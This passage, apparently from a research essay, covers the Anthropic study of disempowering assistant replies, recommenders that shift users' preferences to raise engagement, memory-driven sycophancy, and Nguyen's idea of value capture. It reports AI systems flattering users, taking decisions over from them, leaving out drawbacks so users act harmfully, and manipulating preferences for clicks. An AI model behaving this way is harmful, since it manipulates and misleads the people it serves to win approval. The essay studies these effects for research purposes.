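| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but risk varies widely by subject. It was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the category that includes the user with the quarrel. About 8% of these conversations had moderate or severe potential of at least one type according to the paper, and about 9.5% according to Anthropic's description of the chart. The rate was roughly 5–6% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development.

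About 7,900 conversations had moderate or severe potential for value judgement distortion. Most often the assistant judged someone's character, usually that of a person in the user's life, or told the user what to do. Users nearly always asked for the judgement, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom pushed back.

### Ratings, regret and a conflict in the evidence

Sharma and colleagues also looked for cases in which the potential had turned into harm, using signs such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found realised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and realised action distortion in 0.018%. The action distortion cases included people who had sent messages that Claude drafted and then felt that the words were not their own. They found no realised distortion of value judgements.

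This absence is only weak evidence that such distortion is rare. The method can detect distortion only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation, and someone who has adopted an assistant's view of her friend has no reason to complain. The researchers also couldn't find any real examples to test this part of the classifier.

The study measured user approval of such conversations in a different sample of 563,612 interactions, which users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three types of distortion. It was also higher for conversations with signs of realised reality distortion, but substantially lower for those with signs of realised value judgement or action distortion.

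The classifier flagged realised value judgement distortion in the rated sample but not in the main one. This difference could be real, because people tend to rate conversations that went especially well or especially badly, and someone full of regret has a motive to click thumbs-down. But nobody could check the classifier against a true example, so some or all of the flagged cases may be errors. The low ratings also result partly from the method, because a classifier that looks for expressions of regret will tend to select unhappy users. The contrast between high ratings for potential harm and low ratings for realised harm is therefore suggestive for actions and very uncertain for values.

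The above-average ratings of the flagged conversations may partly reflect when those conversations took place. Thumbs-up rates rose from about 73% in December 2024 to about 84% in October 2025, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. The flagged conversations would therefore come disproportionately from months with higher ratings, which could lift them above the overall average by as much as four points even if users were indifferent to that potential. Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern held across subjects, but they describe no adjustment for the month. They also acknowledge that each rating covers a whole conversation and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

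### Testing the preference model

In a separate test, the researchers did compare alternative answers, using a reward model (which they call a preference model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude wrote 3,600 artificial conversations, each ending with a message, such as a plea to be told what to do, that invited a disempowering reply. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw one. For each, they generated 32 replies with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used best-of-N sampling to select the reply the reward model scored highest. Another model then judged whether the selected reply supported disempowerment.

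For comparison, the researchers also selected replies using two other rules, one that avoided disempowering replies whenever it could and one that always chose them. The preference model's share of disempowering replies fell between the two and changed little as N grew. So on these prompts, the model did not reproduce the tilt in users' ratings, but optimising for its scores did not protect users from disempowering replies either.

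This fits OpenAI's account of its own failure. If a company's main score does little to reward or penalize an assistant for taking over a decision, a modest extra signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could determine whether the assistant learns to do it. The comparison is loose, because the two companies use different models and 32 replies put much less pressure on a score than full training does.

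The test also depends on a noisy judge, which sometimes classified two replies differently for no visible reason, or because one added a phrase such as "you know best" to the same advice. In one published example, an overwhelmed user who has a report due and has not eaten asks the assistant to decide what to do next. Both replies say to eat now and then return to the report. The first simply issues instructions, which the judge counted as disempowering, while the second hands the decision back to the user. The preference model scored the first 0.84 and the second −0.14, and many people would also prefer the first.

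### Whether people simply want to defer

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings could instead reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Their framework does not treat deference, such as a patient's reliance on a doctor, as disempowering in itself. Deference does harm only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that go against the person's values. Anthropic also stresses that users were not passive victims, since they asked for verdicts and scripts and usually accepted them.

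The study cannot rule out this reading. A user who knows that anger clouds her judgement may reasonably ask someone calmer whether she should apologise, and if the advice is good, her thumbs-up reflects a preference that serves her friendship. But a friend who gives such advice usually knows both people and can find out later how it went, while an assistant has only one side of the quarrel. So even a user who sincerely wants guidance may end up with an unfair judgement of someone she cares about.

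A wish to defer would also not explain why some people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, or why Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to an assistant that left out the other person's point of view, so it would account for only part of the evidence. A direct test would give people the same advice in two forms, one as an instruction and one that leaves the decision to them, and ask which they preferred before and after they acted on it. The answer may depend on the request. Someone who is glad to be told when to eat lunch may still want to decide for herself whether to end a friendship. A developer cannot see that difference in a thumbs-up rate that pools both kinds of request.

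## When changing the user raises the score

A feed can raise its score by finding what a user already likes or by changing what she likes. Changing her tastes works if what she sees now affects what she will like later, and if training credits the feed's earlier choice with her later clicks.

### A five-step example

Suppose a user's liking for a topic is the chance that she clicks on a post about it. Her liking is 0.6 for mending friendships (topic X) and 0.4 for cutting people off (topic Y). Each post about Y raises her liking for Y by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1. Posts about X don't change her liking for either topic. The feed shows her five posts, one at a time, and its score is the expected number of clicks.

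| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Always Y | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Always Y, judged by her starting preferences | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

A ranker that looks one step ahead compares 0.6 with 0.4 and shows X every time. A planner that adds up all five steps takes a lower score on the first post because the later ones more than make up for it. By her original preferences, the planner's choice scores a third lower than the ranker's. But if someone surveyed her after the fifth post, she would sincerely say she liked what she was seeing.

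The planner's advantage depends on how fast the user changes. The two plans tie at 1.8 over three steps, so changing her raises the total score only if the system looks at least four steps ahead. If each post about Y raised her liking for it by 0.01 instead of 0.2, the plans would tie at 41 posts.

A program can find such a strategy by trial and error. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) had a standard learning algorithm recommend left-wing, centrist or right-wing articles to five simulated users over 30 steps, with clicks as the reward. They designed the simulation so that articles from the opposing side made users keener on articles from their own. With left-wing users, the algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of the steps learning what they liked, then showed them mostly right-wing articles. The users seldom clicked on these,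 but became more responsive to the left-wing articles that followed. The algorithm exploited this effect with every user except the centrist.

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish an incentive that an algorithm could learn to exploit from one that it does exploit. To test for exploitation, they ask what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the algorithm would have recommended something different, it is exploiting the effect. A researcher can remove the effect in a simulation, but a company cannot do so for its real users.

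### Estimating what users would otherwise have liked

To avoid changing its users in this way, a company would need to know their preferences and what those preferences would have been with a different feed. It can't observe their actual preferences directly, or the hypothetical ones at all. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating both from ordinary records of user activity before deploying a new recommender.

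The records show which items the feed offered each user and which one she chose. A neural network uses this history to estimate a probability distribution over her current preferences. A formula that the researchers assume in advance then predicts her choices from these preferences. Under this formula, the better an item suits her, the more likely she is to choose it. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

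To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program generates a list the recommender would offer, simulates the user's choice from it, adds both to her history, and repeats. Many such runs show how her preferences might develop. The forecast's accuracy depends on how well the model handles histories unlike those in its training data, so it helps to train it on records from many different past recommenders.

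The same method can estimate how her preferences would have developed if the feed had picked items at random. The researchers call this her natural preference shift and use it as a rough stand-in for having no recommender, rough because a person without a feed would not read random posts. They treat these preferences and her initial ones as "safe" reference points, meaning that a system that stays close to them is unlikely to do much harm.

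The distance from a reference point is

sum over all steps of (value of the chosen item under her current preferences − its value under the reference preferences)

In the five-step example, with her starting preferences as the reference, this distance is 3.8 − 2.0 = 1.8 for always showing Y and zero for always showing X. The penalised recommender trains on an equally weighted sum of each item's value under her current, initial and counterfactual preferences. If her preferences would have stayed the same without the feed, always showing X now scores 9.0 and always showing Y scores 7.8, so the planner shows X.

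The researchers simulated all the users in the study. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, which drifted towards preferences that the feed made easy to satisfy. Users in some regions of the circle chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a planner would benefit from shifting users' preferences, so the results show that this incentive can change preferences, but not how often it does in practice. The table gives the total value of the chosen items, averaged over 1,000 runs. Rounding causes small differences in the sums.

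| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planner | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planner, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary planner earned 31% more engagement than the one-step recommender, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far. Adding the penalty cut the planner's engagement by about 30% and greatly improved its results on the other two standards. The penalized planner's sum is high partly because it was trained to raise that sum.

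These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which would correspond to experimenting on real people. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a penalised planner only on the model learned from past records. It still achieved a sum of 15.52 when they judged it by the simulated users' true preferences.

The learned model was less reliable at measuring harm. It estimated the unpenalised planner's value at 2.05 by the random-feed standard, when the true value was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised planner above the unpenalised one, which is enough to choose between them, but a company relying on the estimate alone would have thought the unpenalised planner beneficial by that standard. Real people's preferences also change for many reasons that the simulation leaves out, and a company would have no true values to check against.

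### Which preferences should count

The penalty combines three standards, leaving open which one is right. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formally examine the choice among such standards. Researchers usually describe a planning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of what follows each action, and a reward for each step. The paper adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Actions can change θ, and the reward for a step depends on which value of θ is used to evaluate it.

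In the five-step example, θ is the user's liking for Y. Always showing Y scores 3.8 if we evaluate each step by her preferences at that step, 2.0 if we evaluate every step by her starting preferences, and 5.0 if we use her final preferences, because by then she would rate every post about Y at 1. The choice of θ matters here because no single plan is best by every θ she could reach. The paper compares eight ways of choosing, and the table applies them to the example, assuming that without the planner she would see only X and her preferences would not change.

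| Objective | How it judges a plan | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by her preferences at that moment | Y | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Every step by her preferences at the end | Y | Ignores any objection she had before she changed |
| Initial reward | Every step by her starting preferences | X | Holds her to old preferences, and can still change her |
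| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences she would have had without the system | X | Gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still change her |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only among plans that leave the course of her preferences unchanged | X | May rule out almost every action |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step | X | Misses delayed harm and delayed benefit |
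| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Only plans that every reachable θ rates at least as highly as having no system | X | May leave doing nothing as the only option |

Recommenders that plan for clicks use real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. Ordinary RLHF is closer to final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it. A reply that wins them over by flattery or false confidence therefore gets a higher score.

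A system that judges everything by a person's initial preferences can keep her as she is, even though this approach might seem only to remove any reason to change her. If she starts out wanting posts about cutting people off, the system keeps supplying them, which works against any change in what she wants. Periodically updating its record of her preferences may not help, because she may just repeat the preference that the system has kept in place.

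This objective can also lead a system to change someone. The 2024 paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him at it after he had come to hate being one, because every step would score well by his earlier preferences.

The stricter objectives avoid such cases by permitting very little. ParetoUD rules out even a single post about Y, because the user's starting preferences value it at 0.4 and the post about X it replaces at 0.6. The same rule would stop a music service from playing her an unfamiliar kind of music she would grow to love. The arithmetic is identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only these numbers can permit one and forbid the other. Which baseline is morally right is a separate question.

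*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes what it calls bounded influence. A designer compares how a person's preferences develop under the system with how they would develop under a baseline policy, then limits both the total difference over time and the shift at any single step. Unlike the constrained objective, this allows some change. On their own, though, these limits don't distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one of the same size.

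### How far ahead deployed feeds look

Shortening a system's horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up rewards, removes some reasons to change people and creates others. The 2024 paper proves the first part for a simple case in which influence permanently moves a person from one set of preferences to another. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile, because the initial loss of reward is spread over more steps.

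A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a one-step system uses clickbait, while a system that looks further ahead may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Most large recommenders still optimize only one step ahead, according to *RecoMind* (2025), by Ben Ayed, Feng and colleagues at Pinterest. They built a planner and tested it on a video feed with 40 million users, against a ranker that picked the video each user was most likely to save. The planner increased the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81% and the number saved by 3.69%. Measures of the variety of videos did not change, and they did not measure users' preferences.

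This planner looks ahead within a single visit and gives each further step only 75% of the weight of the one before, so a reward ten steps away has about 6% of its full weight. With the fast change in the five-step example, a planner with this discount would still show Y. If each post raised her liking by 0.01, it would always show X. The planner also trained on simulated visits in which the user's stored profile stayed fixed and only her recent actions changed. It could therefore learn to exploit a passing mood, but could hardly learn to exploit a slow change in what she cares about.

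Other companies have tested systems that aim at longer-term engagement. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that learns the long-run value of connecting a viewer with a particular creator. In a two-month test with 20% of users on the short-video feed of the Chinese company Kuaishou, it raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Pinterest has since tested a method that gives its home feed credit for later engagement, in a test that ran for three to four weeks on 1.5% of traffic. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) evaluates the method partly by the number of daily, weekly and monthly users. People may return more often because a feed has found better posts for them or because it has changed what they want, and we can't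 determine which from return visits alone.

There is better evidence that a real feed can change its users. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also shifted their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, a small effect. Their party loyalty and feelings about the two parties did not measurably change.

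Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it, probably because it had already changed whom they followed. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after returning to the chronological feed, so the algorithm still affected what they saw. This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

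The two groups differed somewhat, however, because the algorithmic feed was the default. Most people on the chronological feed had probably chosen it, and they may have reacted differently for that reason. The experiment also does not show that the change in opinion caused any of the extra engagement, and a planner would gain from changing opinions only if it did. Finally, the experiment concerns political opinions, which can change while a person's values stay the same.

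### Change without planning

Repeated retraining can produce a similar result in a system that never looks ahead. In the five-step example, a one-step ranker would never choose Y, but suppose it shows Y twice by chance, perhaps while trying out new posts. This raises the user's liking for Y to 0.8. If the next round of training picks this up from her clicks, the ranker will show Y from then on. Although it helped create her preference for Y, it has followed her preferences accurately at every stage.

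Competition between versions of a system can favour changes that raise the score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a simple game in which a program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. A program that learns only from its immediate reward should never cooperate, and ordinary short-sighted learners almost never did. The researchers then trained many such learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, cooperation often spread, because learners that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the copies were made.

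Even this selection was not always necessary. One common algorithm, set to ignore all future rewards, still cooperated most of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so it was often cooperating when the reward for earlier cooperation arrived, and it credited that reward to the current step instead of the earlier one.

Krueger and colleagues next built a toy news service in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic. They selected among 20 recommenders by how accurately each predicted clicks. With selection, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those produced by selection caused more drift than equally accurate ones produced without it. The users were again simulated and the drift was built in, so the experiment shows only that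 selection increased the drift.

Companies select in a similar way when they run two rankings for weeks and keep the one with better retention. A ranking that improves retention by changing its users can win this test, even if the ranking itself only predicts the next click. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by moving each learner between separate copies of its environment, so that a different learner would benefit from any change it made. This worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

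### Assistants that remember

An assistant can also raise its score by changing what a user does. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, which they concede is unrealistic, simulated users who tried something harmful had a good experience, which could lead them to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. During training, the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. A horizon of only two turns was enough for this to happen. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better methods to make such manipulation more effective.

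An assistant has little time to change anyone within a single conversation. Memory extends that time, because what a user said last week can affect today's answer. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, for an average of 90 requests each. They then gave several models requests for personal advice, with and without a memory profile drawn from each student's conversations. With the profile, excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

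The same study asked participants how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Giving the model a participant's history brought its explanations closer to that person's views only when the model could infer those views. If a user's opinions shift over months of conversation, an assistant that adapts this way will tend to follow and reinforce the shift, whatever caused it.

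How a system stores its memories can also affect whether it goes along with a user's mistake. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems, using artificial conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. The models gave in to the mistake more often when they relied on a memory system than when they had the chat history. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts to remember, possibly because a short note such as "believes her friend lied to her" can keep the user's claim but lose the assistant's doubts about it.

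Both memory studies measured what the models said, not whether anyone's preferences changed. They also did not train a model on what users did in later conversations, so they do not show an assistant scoring higher because its users changed. That could happen if a developer rewarded return visits when training an assistant with memory, since a reply that made a user more dependent on the assistant could then be rewarded for every later visit.

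## How visible scores enter people's own reasoning

The user who quarrelled with her friend sees how many people liked her own post about the quarrel, and she can start using that number to judge how well she is doing. She never sees the score that a reward model would give the advice she reads, or the score that put a post at the top of her feed, so she can't use them this way.

### When a number takes charge

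In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two old friends. Both friends wore Fitbits, which count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it involved too few. They also cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's target. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. Their step count was clear and always available, and they had no comparable figure for an evening with a friend.

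Nguyen defines value capture by three conditions. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. She is in a setting, often an institution, where she meets an explicit version of some value, typically simplified, standardised or expressed as a number. That version then comes to dominate her reasoning in the part of life it concerns, without her adapting it.

Nguyen accepts that everyone gets values from other people, but he counts it as capture only when the values are taken on "unmodified". A friend taught him to hear what was thrilling in live jazz, and over the years he worked out for himself what he loved in it. This was not capture, because he adapted what he had learned.

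The requirement that the outside version dominate excludes most ordinary uses of measurement. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy may aim for a daily step count because the larger goal is too vague to act on every morning. If she checks after a few months whether she feels better, and changes the target if she doesn't, she still controls the proxy. Similarly, a law school applicant who wants to reform immigration policy may look for a highly ranked school because it would give her influence, but still choose a lower-ranked one that is better at teaching activism.

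Nguyen's main case of capture comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking American law schools, applicants often chose by reading about a school's mission, visiting it and talking to people. Espeland and Sauder found from applicants' online discussions that, after the rankings began, most applicants chose mainly by rank. Many schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving local minority communities, because schools that fell in the rankings quickly lost donations and applicants.

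The schools' administrators may have kept their old values and only responded to a penalty. Some applicants were also being practical, since employers look at the rankings. But Espeland and Sauder report that most applicants seemed to care about the rank itself. Applications alone can't show this, because applicants who care about the rank itself may apply to the same schools as those who are being practical. It would be better to ask applicants which school they would choose if no employer saw the ranking.

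Many applicants also had no settled idea of what they wanted from a legal education, and relied on the ranking instead of forming one. Nguyen counts this as value capture too, but a study that looked only for people who had replaced old values with new ones would miss it.

Capture can also leave a person's stated values unchanged. In wholesale capture, someone who entered a career for the joy of it comes to care only about money, and describes her values differently. In application capture, she still names her old values but judges particular cases by the outside measure. Nguyen's example is an academic who would always say she cares about truth and understanding, but who judges each of her articles by its citations and the journal's rank.

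Suppose a user posts that she has cut off a friend, and 300 people like it. A week later she posts that she has apologised, and 100 people like that. If asked what matters to her, she would still say friendship. But if she concludes from the two numbers that cutting the friend off was the better way to handle the quarrel, she is using likes to decide how to apply that value. A questionnaire about her values would not detect this change, so researchers would have to ask people to judge particular cases, some with the count visible and some without.

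### The tailoring argument

The harm in this is not obvious, since people buy step counters to walk more, and walking more is usually good for them. Nguyen's explanation starts from the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how people acquire workable goals. According to Millgram, people try out a goal and learn from what life is like while they pursue it, rather than deducing their goals from an abstract idea such as happiness. Interest and enjoyment are signs that the goal suits them, and boredom is a sign that it doesn't.

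Nguyen's own example is rock climbing. Climbers share a scale of difficulty, and most beginners try to work their way up it. Some thrive on this, but it made Nguyen miserable. After he began looking for elegant climbs and doing them as delicately as he could, his trips left him happy and rested.

An institution's measure is hard to adjust in this way. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, where a hide was enough land to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could tell how large it should be. A distant official cannot administer such a unit, so centralised governments prefer the acre, which is the same size everywhere but does not show whether a family could live on it. Step counts, likes and school rankings are like acres. They are easy to compare because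 they mean the same thing for everyone, and they would not be if each person could redefine them.

Nguyen argues that people live better when they adjust their values to their own experience, and that a person under value capture stops doing this and so tends to end up with values that suit her less well. Nguyen does not claim that this always happens or that capture is never worthwhile. A standard measure may happen to suit someone, as the difficulty scale suits some climbers.

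One weakness of the argument is that it relies on feelings as evidence of fit. A user might feel miserable ringing a friend to apologise and exhilarated posting an angry account of their quarrel. If she adjusted her values to those feelings, she would give up the friend. The argument is more convincing when the feelings build up over months, by which time she may also have noticed that she misses her friend.

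People can also keep having such feelings after a metric has captured their values. In a 2026 interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, Nguyen recalls entering philosophy to think about the meaning of life, absorbing the profession's rankings of journals and departments, and then writing papers that bored him in order to climb them. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, he nearly left the profession after ten years, then threw out the metrics and followed his curiosity. So in his case capture delayed the adjustment but did not prevent it.

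Nguyen argues that value capture can harm even the many people who choose to be measured, because the harm comes from the content of the value and the failure to adapt it, and consent changes neither. He compares capture to agreeing to a software licence, which a user can accept or refuse but cannot alter. On this view, someone could still knowingly accept a worse fit for convenience. However, people may be most willing to do so where a bad fit would harm them most. In *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024), using surveys, experiments and field data (N = 8,101), found that people prefer to count behaviour they consider important.

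A stronger defence of scores is that they help people do what they already want to do. The writer Jane McGonigal argues that points and levels can make dull tasks fun, and many people use them to exercise or learn a language when willpower has failed. Nguyen accepts that this works. A person could get much of the benefit without value capture by pursuing the target every day and reviewing it every few months. But scores appeal to people partly because they don't have to keep thinking about what matters, and a review brings that question back. Nguyen reports hearing from many people who started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten the larger goal. These anecdotes don't show how often this happens.

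John Owens and Alan Cribb, whom Nguyen cites, hold that trackers may help people deliberate about what to do, although they cannot remove the social inequalities that stop people from acting on their decisions. Nguyen thinks trackers also undermine the deliberation. The two positions are compatible if a tracker helps someone carry out a plan but makes her less likely to question it.

Nguyen doubts that a better metric could solve the problem, because the features that make a measure useful across a large institution also make it a poor personal value. In a related dispute about public statistics, *We Should Not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (2025) criticises the proposal that measurers should make their value-laden choices match the values of the people affected. The paper is about political legitimacy, not whether a measure suits the person who adopts it, but it also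 rejects the idea that choosing the right values for a metric is enough.

Nguyen leaves open two other possible harms. The first is losing detailed, continuing control over one's own values, if such control is good in itself. He is undecided about whether it is, and abandoned an earlier version of the paper that relied on the idea, because it is hard to say what such control requires while admitting that even independent people get many of their values from others. The second is that very explicit values may be too crude to capture what people care about, and may make it too easy to dismiss new things that might be worth caring about.

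### What the 2026 book adds

Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) gives more attention to the choices that numbers conceal. In an excerpt published as *Objectivity Laundering*, he describes a 1948 cost-benefit analysis in which the US National Park Service valued a visitor's enjoyment at 12.5 cents a day. Most of this kind of analysis is arithmetic that anyone can check, but no fact about parks determines the 12.5 cents. The weights in X's ranking formula conceal a choice in the same way.

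Choosing what to measure can also involve a value judgment. Weight is an objective quantity, but using weight loss as a measure of health is a decision about what health means. Nguyen argues that large-scale measurement works best for things that stay the same across contexts, that a mechanical procedure can count, and that involve no decision about what is valuable. An antibiotic's effect on bacteria meets all three conditions, while a friendship would meet none of them.

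The book's wine example also extends the tailoring argument, though the excerpt does not present it that way. Professional critics score wine without food, because a wine that is excellent with one dish may be dull with another. High scores sell wine, so many producers now make big, fruity wines that do well in these tastings but respond less to food. Someone who grows up with such wines may never discover what she is missing. People can only adjust their values to experiences they have had, and here scoring has reduced the range of experiences available.

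In the excerpt, Nguyen calls value capture "the new bad faith", using the existentialists' term for pretending to have no choice. In the 2024 paper, the harm is that a person's values fit her poorly. Calling it bad faith also accuses her of avoiding responsibility for choosing those values, which is closer to the worry about control that the paper left unresolved.

### How numbers affect choices

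Nguyen suggests that numbers attract too much trust partly because people process them easily. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, tested a related idea in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In one, 1,000 people chose between a cheaper hotel and a better-rated one. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, and the other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. The table shows how often people chose a given option in five of the experiments.

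| Option | Chosen when its strong point was a number | Chosen when its weak point was a number |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel with the better rating but higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with the better management grade but worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference venue that was better connected but less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee more likely to advance but less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% |
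| Worker with the better maths score but worse score on an angles game | 66.5% | 54.5% |

In the venue and promotion experiments, participants had a key that translated each verbal description into its number, so both versions gave them the same information. In the last experiment, participants' bonuses depended on how well their chosen worker had done in a trivia game. Maths scores predicted trivia performance better than angles scores did, and participants who saw the angles scores as numbers earned about 6% less.

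The effect was weaker when the numbers were awkward, such as 23/92 and 51/68 instead of 25/100 and 75/100. It was also weaker among people who felt less comfortable with numbers, though their skill with numbers made no difference. Both findings support the explanation that people give more weight to numbers because they find them easy to compare.

One comparison closely resembles application capture, because the format of the information changed what people chose without measurably changing what people said mattered. People choosing between two restaurants picked the cheaper, more distant one 21 to 32 percentage points more often when prices were shown as numbers and journey times as rows of icons than when the formats were reversed. In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues asked other people whether cost or journey time was more important. Cost came first for 72.4% of those who saw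 prices as numbers and 76.4% of those who saw journey times as numbers, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even so, the numbers did not dominate these choices. A third of participants still chose the expensive hotel when its price was the only number they saw. In value capture, a person relies on an outside measure to make decisions across a whole area of life. The experiments looked only at single choices and did not test whether the extra weight on numbers lasts or spreads.

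In the promotion experiment, the employee who was more likely to advance got 27.9% of choices when both qualities were given as numbers and 32.7% when both were in words, which was not a significant difference. This suggests that the Fitbit wearers might have gone to more dinners if they had also had a number for friendship. But the number would have to measure friendship. A messaging app's streak, which counts the days in a row on which two friends have written to each other, would be a poor substitute for friendship when someone weighs it against her steps. Two friends who send each other one character every night will have a longer streak than two who talk for three hours once a month.

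### How counting affects enjoyment

If the tailoring argument is right, a badly fitting measure should make an activity less satisfying. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes six experiments on this effect by Jordan Etkin, a professor there. In the first, 105 students coloured simple shapes for ten minutes. Students who were told their running total coloured more shapes, but less creatively, and enjoyed it less.

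In a second experiment, 95 students recorded their thoughts about a day's walking. One group could choose to wear a pedometer, and all but four did. The other group wore pedometers with the display taped over and were told this was to test how comfortable they were. Those who could see their step counts walked farther but enjoyed it less, although they had chosen to be measured. In a version with 100 people, some were free to ignore the display, and 71% of them later said they had checked it regularly. Again, people who could see their step counts walked farther and enjoyed it less, and they were also less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

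These results support Nguyen's claim that consent does not remove the drawback. They also support the claim that scores motivate people, since the walkers who could see their count walked more. A person who needs the exercise might reasonably accept a less pleasant walk.

When 310 people read for eight minutes, a running page count reduced enjoyment among those who had been told the text was fun and those who had been told nothing about it, but not among those who had been told it was useful and educational. In an abstract quoted in officeinsight's *Research Design Connection*, Etkin attributes the loss to measurement drawing attention to output and making enjoyable activities feel more like work. Reading described as useful already felt like work, so there was less enjoyment for the page count to reduce.

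Two further experiments by Etkin tested whether people kept reading. In one, 236 people read for two more minutes after the page counts were removed, and those who had seen a count read less. In the other, with 66 people, those who could check their progress were less likely to carry on reading. Some may have had enough because they had already read more, but the result does not look like value capture. A captured reader would have kept going to raise her count. Etkin's readers enjoyed themselves less and then read less, and value capture is supposed to suppress that kind of response to experience.

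Counting can also make an activity more enjoyable. Jin, Halvari and colleagues (2020), in *Self-tracking in effortful activities*, argued that Etkin's tasks were too easy for people to learn anything about their ability from a count. They ran three experiments with harder tasks, including one in which 222 US adults solved riddles for six minutes. Tracking raised women's sense of competence, enjoyment and energy more than men's. Jin and colleagues expected this because earlier research suggested that women more often underestimate their ability, so a count could correct the mistake. When they prompted women to overestimate themselves, the benefit shrank. The effect of counting therefore depends on the task and on what the person learns from the number.

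### Likes as rewards

A like count differs from a step count because other people control it. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021), Lindström, Bellander and colleagues tested whether people respond to likes as laboratory animals respond to food. An animal that has been getting more food for pressing a lever presses it sooner, because any delay now means missing more food.

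A simple version of the theory has two costs. Posting again after a wait of τ takes effort, which is greater the sooner the person posts, say C/τ. Waiting also forgoes likes, at a cost of R × τ, where R is the average rate at which likes have been arriving. The total cost is lowest when

τ = √(C / R)

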